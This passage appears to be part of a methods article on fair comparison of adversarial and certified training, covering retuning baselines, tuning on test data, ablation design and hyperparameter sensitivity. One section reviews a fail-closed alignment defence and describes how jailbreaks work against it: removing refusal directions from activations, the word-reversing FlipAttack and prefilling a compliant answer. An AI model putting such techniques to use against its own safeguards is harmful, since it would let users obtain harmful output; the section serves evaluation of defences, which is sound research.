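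For these comparisons, Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on the test images. That gives both methods the same advantage, but it uses the test data to choose the checkpoint. They avoided this in an experiment on a smaller network by holding back 1,000 training images as validation data (data used to choose settings) and keeping the checkpoint that did best on those images. That checkpoint's robust error on the test set was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

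Other remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when used on their own. Rice and colleagues tuned two penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images, and the final errors ranged from 48.8% to 55.2%. Only combining early stopping with extra images labelled by another classifier clearly beat early stopping alone, with a robust error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint. But the error averaged 47.1% over the last five passes, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. When results vary that much, the lowest of many test errors is probably partly luck.

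### Retuning certified training

Mao and colleagues did the same kind of check on certified training, where papers had often copied the results of older methods even though the verifiers and their time limits differed. They trained every method with the same code and architecture, used one schedule for each dataset and limit on pixel changes, and checked every method with the same verifier, which had 1,000 seconds per image. They also tuned every method, including the old ones. The table shows newer methods' lead over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

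| Method and setting | Lead as published | Lead after common tuning | Lead averaged over three seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAPS, MNIST at 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet at 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of a network and PGD for the rest, had a published certified accuracy of 93.62% on MNIST, against 93.10% for IBP. After both methods were tuned in the same way, the figures were 93.95% and 93.80%, a difference of 15 test images out of 10,000. Changing the strength of the penalty on the weights alone moved IBP's result from 93.56% to 93.82%, more than TAPS's remaining lead. The three-seed averages differ by 0.08 points, and each method's results have a standard deviation of about 0.1. These results give little reason to think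 TAPS is better than IBP on this task.

MTL-IBP's lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is far too large to be explained this way. A plausible reason the lead remains there but shrinks at 8/255 is that IBP's loose bounds constrain the network heavily during training, and MTL-IBP lets developers weaken that constraint. Mao and colleagues found that networks certified for small changes do better with a weaker constraint, while large changes call for a stronger one. MTL-IBP therefore has more to offer when the permitted changes are small.

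Most of IBP's improvement on MNIST seems to have come from tuning. With the published settings, the new code gave 93.18%, close to the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. But Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of code and tuning can't be separated cleanly. Some earlier implementations changed the batch normalisation statistics several times within a training step. Correcting this let developers tune the balance between clean and robust loss, which they previously had to keep fixed.

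The choice of codebase alone can reverse the ranking of two methods. On a smaller network, with settings tuned for the larger one, IBP certified 92.88% of images and MTL-IBP 92.49% in Mao and colleagues' code. In the code of MTL-IBP's developers, IBP certified 81.81% and MTL-IBP 91.45%, so someone who used only that code would have concluded that MTL-IBP was almost 10 points better.

All methods also have to be evaluated with the same verifier, but a weak verifier can still favour the baseline. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 54.57% of images for the IBP network and 23.31% for the MTL-IBP network. A complete verifier certified 55.99% for IBP and 64.41% for MTL-IBP. The incomplete verifier favours IBP because MTL-IBP produces networks whose robustness is harder to prove.

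The published figures were the best of three seeds, whereas Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout their main comparison. Reporting the best of three favours methods whose results vary more from run to run, so a paper should state how many runs each method had and which it reports.

### One configuration hides the trade-off

Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any improvement in clean accuracy as a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues object that this comparison assumes certified accuracy matters most. Someone who deploys a classifier may reasonably give up a little certified accuracy for much better results on ordinary images. The table gives clean and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its last column shows one configuration from each Pareto front that Kaulen and colleagues found.

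| Method | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

In Mao and colleagues' results, MTL-IBP beats SABR on both measures. In the last column, SABR has 2.1 points more clean accuracy and MTL-IBP has 0.4 points more certified accuracy, so the choice depends on which measure matters more to the user.

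CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines IBP with tighter bounds, improved the most at this limit. Mao and colleagues had raised its certified accuracy by about 3 points, but its clean accuracy fell by about 4. Kaulen and colleagues found a configuration that beat both earlier results on both measures. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 9.3 points in the earlier papers to 7.3 in Mao and colleagues' results and 3.6 in the last column. Plain IBP gained some clean accuracy but no certified accuracy over Mao and colleagues' result.

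The gains come partly from a technique that later researchers had dropped. Early versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP trained mainly on clean images at first and gradually gave more weight to the certified loss. Kaulen and colleagues included this transition in their search and found it crucial for the best trade-offs. They also ran published configurations in their own code and got results close to the originals, so they don't think the code explains the gains.

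More tuning can help newer methods more than older ones. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy from Mao and colleagues' 19.82% to 21.60%, and MTL-IBP's from 27.73% to 30.67%. SABR improved even more, with certified accuracy rising from 20.96% to 27.42% and clean accuracy from 30.58% to 42.10%. The newer methods had looked weaker than they were partly because they were poorly tuned. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, all four methods had configurations on the combined front, and the differences between them were modest.

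### How to find a front

Kaulen and colleagues found each front with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Each trial trains a network with one configuration and measures its clean and certified accuracy. After ten random trials, the search fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried configurations and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. It then picks the configuration expected to add the most to the area that the front encloses on a plot of clean against certified accuracy.

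They ran three searches of 100 trials for each method in each setting, with different seeds, and merged the results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they required at least 60% clean accuracy and 40% certified accuracy. Without such limits, a search could spend much of its time on networks that classify ordinary images well but have almost no certified robustness.

Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used fast incomplete verifiers during the search and ran the complete verifier only on configurations from the resulting front. Where several configurations gave nearly identical results, they verified only one. Using the fast verifiers to choose configurations may have treated the methods unequally. The rank correlation between the fast and complete results averaged 0.76 across all benchmarks (1 means the same order), but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP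 at 2/255, based on ten configurations. The search may therefore have missed some of MTL-IBP's best settings because the fast verifiers ranked them too low.

Each configuration was also trained only once during the search, so a lucky run could put it on the Pareto front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. They therefore count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw between seeds. This is sensible, but the average of several runs would be better evidence for a small lead.

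### What counts as an equal budget

Equal tuning can mean equal numbers of trials or equal amounts of compute, and the two can give quite different comparisons. The 300 trials at 2/255 took 96 hours for IBP, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. In the computing time MTL-IBP used, IBP could have run almost 750 trials. But MTL-IBP had 14 settings to tune and IBP had 12, so 300 trials covered MTL-IBP's possible combinations more thinly.

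Giving each method the same number of trials is reasonable for finding out how well each can perform, while giving each the same compute is fairer for a developer with a fixed budget. A paper can report both comparisons by plotting the best result so far against the number of trials and against the hours spent. The plots also show whether the baseline was still improving when the budget ran out, in which case more tuning might close the gap. Kaulen and colleagues usually had a good approximation of the front after 50 trials per search, but a few important improvements came only after 75.

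Verification took much longer than the search. For the four methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the searches took about 877 hours and complete verification about 3,883 hours. Each job used one high-end GPU, so running all of these jobs one after another would take more than six months. On TinyImageNet, the searches alone took about 5,400 hours.

Kaulen and colleagues found that reducing the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. The CIFAR-10 fronts kept most of their configurations. Cutting the number of trials did more damage, so they advise reducing the verifier's time limit first.

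Small research groups may not have enough compute for this procedure, as Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge. They can still give the baseline the same small tuning budget as their own method. If their method still does better, they can claim a lead at that budget, but not in general.

### Choosing settings on the test data

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set in their main experiments, as others in the field had done, to keep their results comparable. They called the practice "clearly problematic" and repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random 20% of the training images as validation data. The fronts tuned on test data were always strictly better than those tuned on validation data at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. They concluded that earlier papers had substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new data.

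Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text tasks, with eight architectures per task. For each architecture, they trained 30 models with random configurations, then picked the one that did best on the validation data and the one that did best on the test data. They repeated this 30 times with new data splits.

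On CIFAR-10, choosing the configuration on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture. Each architecture's accuracy varied more than that between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.29 points. In 48% of the repetitions there was no gain, nearly always because both selection rules picked the same configuration. The ranking of the eight architectures didn't change. On MRPC, a small text task in which models decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points, and two models next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

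| | Kaulen and colleagues | Fregonara and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of training | Certified | Ordinary |
| Measure | Front of clean and certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| Search | Bayesian, 3 × 100 trials | Random, 30 trials |
| Models compared | From separate searches | From the same search |
| Effect of using test data | Better fronts, always or almost always | Small gain, rankings largely unchanged |

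The two findings are compatible. If developers choose from the same models, the one with the best test score can't score lower on the test set than the one they chose on validation data, so Fregonara and colleagues could only find a gain of zero or more. Kaulen and colleagues compared separate searches, but those that used the test set still had the advantage of optimising the reported measure. One front can always be better by only a small amount, and a consistent gain of 0.1 points would fit both sets of results.

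The conflict is over how large the inflation is, and there are two reasons to expect more of it in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments. They ran ten times as many trials, and their Bayesian search used earlier test results to choose the next configuration. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such a search might overfit more than a random one. They gave one network 100 random trials and larger validation and test sets, and the two rules still agreed about half the time. However, Fregonara and colleagues didn't test an adaptive search or robust training.

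Another part of Kaulen and colleagues' gap may come from training on fewer images. Setting aside 20% of CIFAR-10's training images for validation leaves 40,000 instead of 50,000, which would have lowered the validation-tuned networks' accuracy if they learned only from those 40,000. Applying both selection rules to the same certified networks, as Fregonara and colleagues did with ordinary ones, would separate this effect from that of the selection rule.

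Evidence from adversarial training fits the milder view better. Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they used validation data to choose when to stop training. But they were choosing among checkpoints from one training run, where luck can affect the result less than in a search over hundreds of configurations.

Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. Their results support this only when every method follows the same rule. With validation tuning, a VGG network averaged 93.58% on CIFAR-10 and a 44-layer ResNet averaged 93.61%. Tuning only the VGG network on the test set would have raised its reported accuracy to 93.71% and made it appear better than the ResNet. An inflation of 0.1 to 0.2 points can't explain MTL-IBP's lead of more than 8 points over IBP, but it is about as large as TAPS's remaining lead on MNIST.

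Keeping selection data separate is still safer, and the size of the validation set matters. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images, which was enough to detect an 8-point rise in robust error. But for a network with 64% certified accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, which makes it hard to choose between configurations that differ by half a point. Using 10,000 images reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points but leaves fewer images for training. Brigato and colleagues avoided that loss by holding back about 40% of each training set for tuning, then retraining the chosen configuration on the full set. Developers of adversarial training can do the same if they also fix the stopping point before the final run.

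## Finding out which part of the method does the work

Most new methods change several things at once, such as the loss, the training attack and the learning-rate schedule, so a fair comparison can show that a method beats its baseline but not which change helped. An ablation removes or replaces one of these parts, trains the model again and measures what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on interpreting neural networks, relates ablations to lesion studies in neuroscience, which use damage to a brain region to find out what it does. If two sets of training runs differ in only one part, any difference in their results is due to that part or to chance. The size of the difference can also depend on which other parts are present.

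### Adding, removing and crossing parts

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs. A developer can start from the full method and remove one part at a time, or start from the baseline and add parts one by one. The two designs can give very different answers. Suppose a new method adds parts A and B to a baseline, with these invented results for adversarial accuracy:

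| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| With A | 52.0% | 52.5% |

Adding either part to the baseline gains 2 points and adding both gains 2.5, so removing either part from the full method loses only 0.5. Someone who saw only the results of adding each part would expect the full method to gain 4 points, or might think both parts nearly useless after seeing only the results of removing each one.

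The interaction measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

52.5 − 52 − 52 + 50 = −1.5

The interaction between A and B is negative because each part adds less when the other is already there. A developer can conclude that either part alone provides most of the gain and that dropping one would lower accuracy by only 0.5 points. The results don't show how to divide the 2.5 points between A and B. If the developer adds A first, A adds 2 points and B adds 0.5, and the reverse order swaps the figures. Averaging over both orders gives each part 1.25 points, but this is only a convention for dividing the gain. The developer also can't tell from these results why the gains overlap. Both parts may correct the same weakness, or accuracy may be close to a limit that would also restrict the gains from other parts.

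Parts of a method can also interact positively. On CelebA, group DRO and the strong weight penalty helped only when used together, so a developer who added one part at a time to standard training would have rejected both.

Testing every combination of parts reveals such interactions, but four parts already make 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a design that tests only eight of the 16, chosen so that no part's average effect gets mixed up with the interaction of any two parts. However, this design can't distinguish the interaction between the first two parts from the interaction between the other two. The eight also left out the combination that the averages predicted to be best, so the researchers had to add it.

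Interactions need more training runs than simple differences because they combine the errors of four results. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, one run per combination gives the interaction a standard error of 1.0, so an interaction of −1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Five runs per combination reduce the standard error to about 0.45. Testing many parts also makes false positives more likely. If eight useless parts are each tested independently at the 5% significance level, there is a 34% chance that at least one appears to matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* therefore recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

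### Replacing a part with an inert one

Removing part of a method often also reduces its compute or the size of its network. If a new loss term needs a second attack on every image, deleting the term greatly reduces the compute used in training. If the method adds a layer, deleting the layer makes the network smaller. The full method might then perform better because it had more compute or more parameters, rather than because of the idea behind the part.

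*AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablations, points out that an ablation can also change a part instead of removing it. The most useful replacement is often an inert control, which uses as many resources as the original part but lacks the property that is supposed to make the original work. *NanoResearch* (2026), which describes a system for automating research, includes a similar rule that if removing a part substantially changes the model's capacity, the ablation should include a variant that controls for the number of parameters. The same idea applies to other resources.

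| Part of the method | What removing it also changes | Inert control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A specially designed layer | The size of the network | An ordinary layer with as many parameters |
| A second attack on each image | The compute used in training | Longer training without the second attack |
| Extra images chosen for their difficulty | The amount of data | As many extra images chosen at random |

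A control may itself affect robustness. Extra random images, for example, can improve it. In that case the developer should report the results without the part, with the control and with the part. The difference between the last two shows what the idea adds beyond the effect of the extra resources it uses.

### When to retune after removing a part

Removing one part of a method while keeping every other setting the same shows how much the finished method depends on that part. To find out whether the method could perform as well without it, a developer has to tune the remaining settings again.

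Skipping the search for new settings after removing a part favours the full method, because the developer chose the old settings with that part in place. In the invented example, the full method reaches 52.5%. Suppose that without A it reaches 51% with the old learning rate and 52% with a better one. A then appears to add 1.5 points without retuning and 0.5 with it. As long as the new search includes the old settings, retuning can't lower the reduced method's best score on the validation data.

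Retuning matters most when the part affects something that a setting also controls. A new loss term changes the size of the gradients, so removing it may change the best learning rate. Removing a part that prevents overfitting may change the best weight penalty or stopping point. On Waterbirds, standard training does better with the default regularisation than with the strong weight penalty used for group DRO, so removing group DRO but keeping that penalty exaggerates how much group DRO adds. If a full search for every variant takes too much compute, the developer can try each variant at a few learning rates and penalties and check whether the gap between variants stays about the same.

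Sometimes even a full search can't separate the effect of a part from the effect of its tuning. The corrected code of Mao and colleagues let them tune the weight of the robust loss, which earlier code had to fix at 1. The best weight for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP on MNIST at 0.1 was 0.7. Separating the two effects would require running the old code with that weight, which it doesn't allow, so Mao and colleagues write in an appendix that attempts to divide the gains between the code and the tuning are "doomed to fail".

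A setting that only the new code offers can't be tested in the old code. Other settings, such as the weight penalty, exist in both versions, so a developer could test the old and new values of those in each version. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues report results for three of the four combinations of code and settings, omitting the old code with the new settings. Tuning added 0.62 points in the new code, but without the fourth result readers can't tell whether it would have added more or less in the old code.

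### Why the verdict depends on the test

A part of a training method can appear harmless under one attack but reduce accuracy under another. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested a trick that weakens the attack used in training. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps on each training image, but with the trick it stops soon after the network misclassifies the image. In one version, the number of steps allowed after misclassification rises by one after 40 passes through the training data and by one more after 100, out of 110 passes. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

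| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |

With PGD as the only test, the trick raises clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowers adversarial accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Under AutoAttack, adversarial accuracy falls by 2.5 points. Two other versions of the trick lower it by 1.9 and 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so an unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the drop. Someone who cares mostly about ordinary images may still want the trick, but testing it only with PGD would have made a trade-off look like an improvement.

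A likely reason is that a network trained on weaker attacks learns to resist PGD better than it resists attacks in general. Stopping early widens the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack from 5.1 to 7.2 points. Pang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, which may have favoured networks on which PGD works badly. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true loss in robust accuracy from stopping early could be larger or smaller than 2.5 points.

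Every variant in an ablation needs its own test, so developers have a reason to use an attack that takes little compute. But the ablation then shows which parts of the method produce the gain against that attack, which may not be the gain the paper claims. In a more extreme case, the defence Booster had a large benefit against a weak fine-tuning attack that disappeared against a strong one. The choice of test also affects results for systems that combine several safeguards. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a filter placed in front of a model produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the system's refusals, depending on what the filter could read in the test.

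### How code details explained much of PPO's lead

A well-known example of crossing, from 2020, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) replaced that limit with a simpler device called clipping. PPO calculates the ratio of each action's probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the old. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that training favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping with the improvement.

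*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine other differences in the standard PPO code, which the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. These code details included rescaling the rewards, choosing the network's initial weights differently and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers tested each algorithm with and without the code details, training at least 80 agents for each result. The table gives the average reward on three simulated walking tasks.

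| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO without code details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO with the details leads TRPO without them, the usual comparison, by 470 points. Adding the details to TRPO gains 423 points and removing them from PPO loses 371, so they account for most of the lead by either measurement. The two measurements differ much more on Walker2d, where the details add 259 points to TRPO and 557 to PPO, and PPO's whole lead is 501. On Humanoid, they add 444 points to TRPO and 132 to PPO, and the lead is 220. The details therefore account for at least half of PPO's lead on every task, but their exact share depends on the task and on which algorithm is used to measure it.

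The interactions are +298 on Walker2d, −52 on Hopper and −312 on Humanoid. Judging by the published confidence intervals, chance could easily explain the interaction on Hopper but probably not the other two. The details helped PPO more on one task and TRPO more on another, so an ablation on either task alone would have led to a misleading general rule.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice between TRPO and PPO mattered little once both had the details. On Humanoid, however, TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224 points. That lead may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and added a detail designed for it, but used PPO's standard combination.

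They also removed clipping while keeping the code details. The average reward fell from 3,292 to 2,867 on Walker2d and from 2,513 to 2,371 on Hopper, and rose from 806 to 831 on Humanoid. Here too, they searched over the details for the version without clipping, which biased the comparison toward that version, whereas the usual bias favors the full method. Clipping still seems to have helped on Walker2d, and the extra tuning may partly explain the result on Humanoid.

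Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with all 16 combinations of four of the details, using five seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each combination. Rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate and changing the initial weights all mattered. Testing all nine details this way would have required 512 combinations, and the researchers didn't have the compute to test more than four.

### Whether a part helps for the stated reason

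An ablation can show that a part helps without showing why. PPO's clipping is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one, so Engstrom and colleagues measured how far the policy moved. The largest ratios of new to old action probabilities regularly exceeded the clipping limit, with or without PPO's code-level optimizations. This can happen because every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which can already push a ratio past the limit. The clipped objective is then flat for that action and doesn't pull the ratio back.

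PPO did stay within reasonable bounds on another measure, the average difference between the old and new behaviour. But without the code details this difference tended to grow throughout training, while with them it peaked about halfway and then fell. So even where PPO had the intended effect, clipping wasn't solely responsible for it.

Measuring the supposed cause helps, but it can appear alongside an improvement without producing it. A stronger test changes the supposed cause directly. The developer can block it while leaving the relevant part of the method in place, or produce it by other means without that part. If robustness doesn't change accordingly, the stated reason is probably wrong. Raina and colleagues ran a similar test. They got most of DDi's apparent robustness on text from its gradient normalisation alone, so better descent directions couldn't have been the main reason for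 it.

### What the ablations of fail-closed alignment leave open

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes a safety-training method in which these problems arise together. The method builds on the finding that a language model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. One way to estimate this refusal direction is to subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts. Removing the direction estimated this way from Llama3-8B raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 2.5% to 92%. Coalson and Hong argue that jailbreaks succeed largely by suppressing the refusal direction, and that a model with several independent ways of refusing should be harder to break.

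Coalson and Hong's method trains a model to keep refusing harmful prompts, in up to ten rounds. Each round finds a new refusal direction, removes it and all earlier ones from the activations on harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse anyway. A second loss term keeps the answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. Coalson and Hong also call removing directions "ablation", but this changes the model's activations, while an ablation of the method changes the training procedure.

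Across five models and six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The 0.44-point lead over the next best defence, latent adversarial training, was not quite statistically significant. The method also answered more harmless prompts, 88.5% compared with 77.6%.

Coalson and Hong replaced three parts of the method in turn and measured how well the resulting models resisted jailbreaks. They did this only on Gemma2-2B, the smallest of the five models, and averaged the results over four of the six jailbreaks. In the main results, those four jailbreaks had an average success rate of about 1.7% against the full method.

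- Removing only the newest direction in each round, instead of all directions found so far, made attacks about five times as successful. The rate of answering harmless prompts and the general accuracy stayed within about 3%.
- Finding directions by the simple difference in averages, instead of a gradient-based search, gave a success rate of 0.9%, but general accuracy fell by 5.1%.
- Training on fixed answers from other sources was worse than training on the model's own answers, which gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate.

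The gradient-based search therefore helped preserve general ability but didn't improve resistance to these attacks. An ablation that measured only attack success would not have shown this benefit.

Removing all earlier directions appears to matter most. The comparison controls for repeated rounds of training, since both versions go through them. But the full version removes up to ten directions at once, so it also disturbs the activations more. A control for this would remove other directions that account for as much of the activations but have nothing to do with refusal. If training with that control worked as well, the benefit would come from the stronger disturbance.

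The three replacements were also made one at a time, so how they interact is unknown. For instance, removing all earlier directions might matter less with the simpler way of finding them. Coalson and Hong report no repeated training runs or retuning for these variants. The weight on the second loss term probably can't explain the fivefold difference, because changing it from 0 to 2 raised the full method's attack success only from 0.1% to 1.8%. But a different learning rate might have helped the weaker version more.

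The ablations did not include FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request. It succeeded 21.5% of the time against the trained Gemma2-9B model, far more often than any other attack in the main tests of the method. The ablations, which used a smaller model, can't show which part of the method failed against FlipAttack.

To test their explanation, Coalson and Hong trained Llama3-8B twice, once with the full method and once with the version that removes only the newest direction in each round. They then removed the ten directions found during training from each finished model. The model trained with the full method answered 1% of harmful requests, and the other answered 97%. This is strong evidence that the two versions produce different models. However, the 1% mainly shows that the training achieved its objective, because the last round of the full method trains the model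 to refuse with those same ten directions removed.

Removing a refusal direction that training hadn't targeted is a more independent test. Removing one direction found by the gradient-based search led the finished Llama3-8B model to answer 17% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original model and 1% for the finished model after removing all ten training directions. The finished model may therefore still depend heavily on a single direction for some requests. It also gave a harmful response at least 83.5% of the time when the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant answer.

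Coalson and Hong also found that jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% but didn't completely suppress any of them. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that the remaining activity causes the refusals. The later five directions were almost inactive, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may produce forms of refusal that their search for directions can't detect. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the method works.

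Their appendix contains the kind of experiment that could test this. On a Gemma2-9B model trained with another defence, FlipAttack suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answer reduced the success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same length, as a control, left it at 80%. This shows that losing the refusal direction caused the failure. The corresponding experiment for their own method would remove the directions that remain active during a jailbreak. If the model's protection comes from several independent directions, removing them should make the jailbreak succeed much more often, while removing equally strong directions unrelated to refusal should make little difference.

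## Measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters and random seeds

An ablation compares versions of a method at particular settings, often with one training run each, so its result may depend on those settings or on the random seed. To check this, a developer has to measure how well the method performs at its best settings, how much worse it performs at nearby ones, and how much its results vary when only the seed changes.

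A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In an invented example, method X reaches 54% adversarial accuracy at its best weight decay but 48% at half or twice that value, while method Y reaches 53% at its best weight decay and 52% at half or twice that value. If changing the seed moves these figures by about 0.2 points, X is the better choice for someone who can tune weight decay on their own data, and Y is better for someone who has to guess the value.

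### How training settings swamped the differences between methods

Pang and colleagues collected the settings that developers of 21 adversarial training methods had used on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 30 to 300 passes through the data, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images. Nine of the methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001.

Pang and colleagues then trained the same wide ResNet with plain PGD training at each of these weight decays, allowing pixel changes of up to 8/255.

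| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy wouldn't have noticed the drop. Networks with a low weight decay also began to overfit earlier. But when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate sooner for these networks, before overfitting began, the networks with a weight decay of 0.0005 were still more robust.

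Two common recipes for adversarial training differed by about 5 points, probably mostly because of weight decay. The TRADES recipe used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The recipes also differed in how they chose the attack's random starting point and in how batch normalisation worked during the attack. Weight decay makes a difference of 4.5 points in the table, while the batch normalisation mode changed accuracy under PGD by at most 0.6 points across six architectures.

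Changing one hyperparameter can change how methods rank. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES, an older method, on a larger network with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.59% to 54.39%. That gain of 3.8 percentage points is about four times the range of the four best published results they list for that threat model, which ran from 52.84% to 53.74%.

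Giving every method the same weight decay doesn't fully make a comparison fair, because some methods are more sensitive to it. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for PGD training, but by only 1.1 and 1.4 points for FastAT and FreeAT, two variants that need less computation. Comparing all three at 0.0002 would have put PGD training at a disadvantage.

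Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or other kinds of adversarial training. They mention a concurrent study by Gowal and colleagues, which covered MNIST and CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10 and also found that training details matter. Later work on certified training supports this broader point. Mao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues retuned existing methods, and results on several datasets changed by as much as the gaps between methods. None of these results shows that a weight decay of 0.0001 would cause a 7-point drop on another dataset.

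### Varying one setting at a time

The simplest way to measure sensitivity is to change one hyperparameter, keep the others fixed and plot performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read such a curve. If the worst score is close to the best over a wide range, the method is insensitive to that hyperparameter. If performance changes a lot within a narrow range, a developer may have trouble choosing a good value. If the curve is still rising at the edge of the range, the best value may lie outside it. Someone who had tried only the three weight decays in the table above, for example, would have to try larger ones.

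Varying one hyperparameter at a time takes 21 runs for five hyperparameters with five values each, whereas testing every combination takes 3,125. But the results can mislead when the best value of one hyperparameter depends on another. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. When they also raised the learning rate in proportion, accuracy fell only to 55.49%. Varying the batch size alone would have made large batches seem harmful to robustness, when most of the drop came from leaving the learning rate unchanged.

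In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) jointly varied the share of each training batch that they replaced with adversarial examples and the size of the changes the training attack could make. They tried 50 combinations on MNIST and another 50 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and trained ten networks for each combination. The most robust settings differed between the datasets, and accuracy on SVHN had several peaks.

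Two combinations they found on SVHN show why this matters:

| Share of adversarial examples | Largest change in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers accuracy under attack by 1.7 points and raises clean accuracy by 14.7 points. A developer who started at the first combination and changed one setting at a time could easily miss the second, because reaching it requires lowering both settings. The test used only PGD, so a stronger attack might move the peaks.

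### Dividing the variance between hyperparameters

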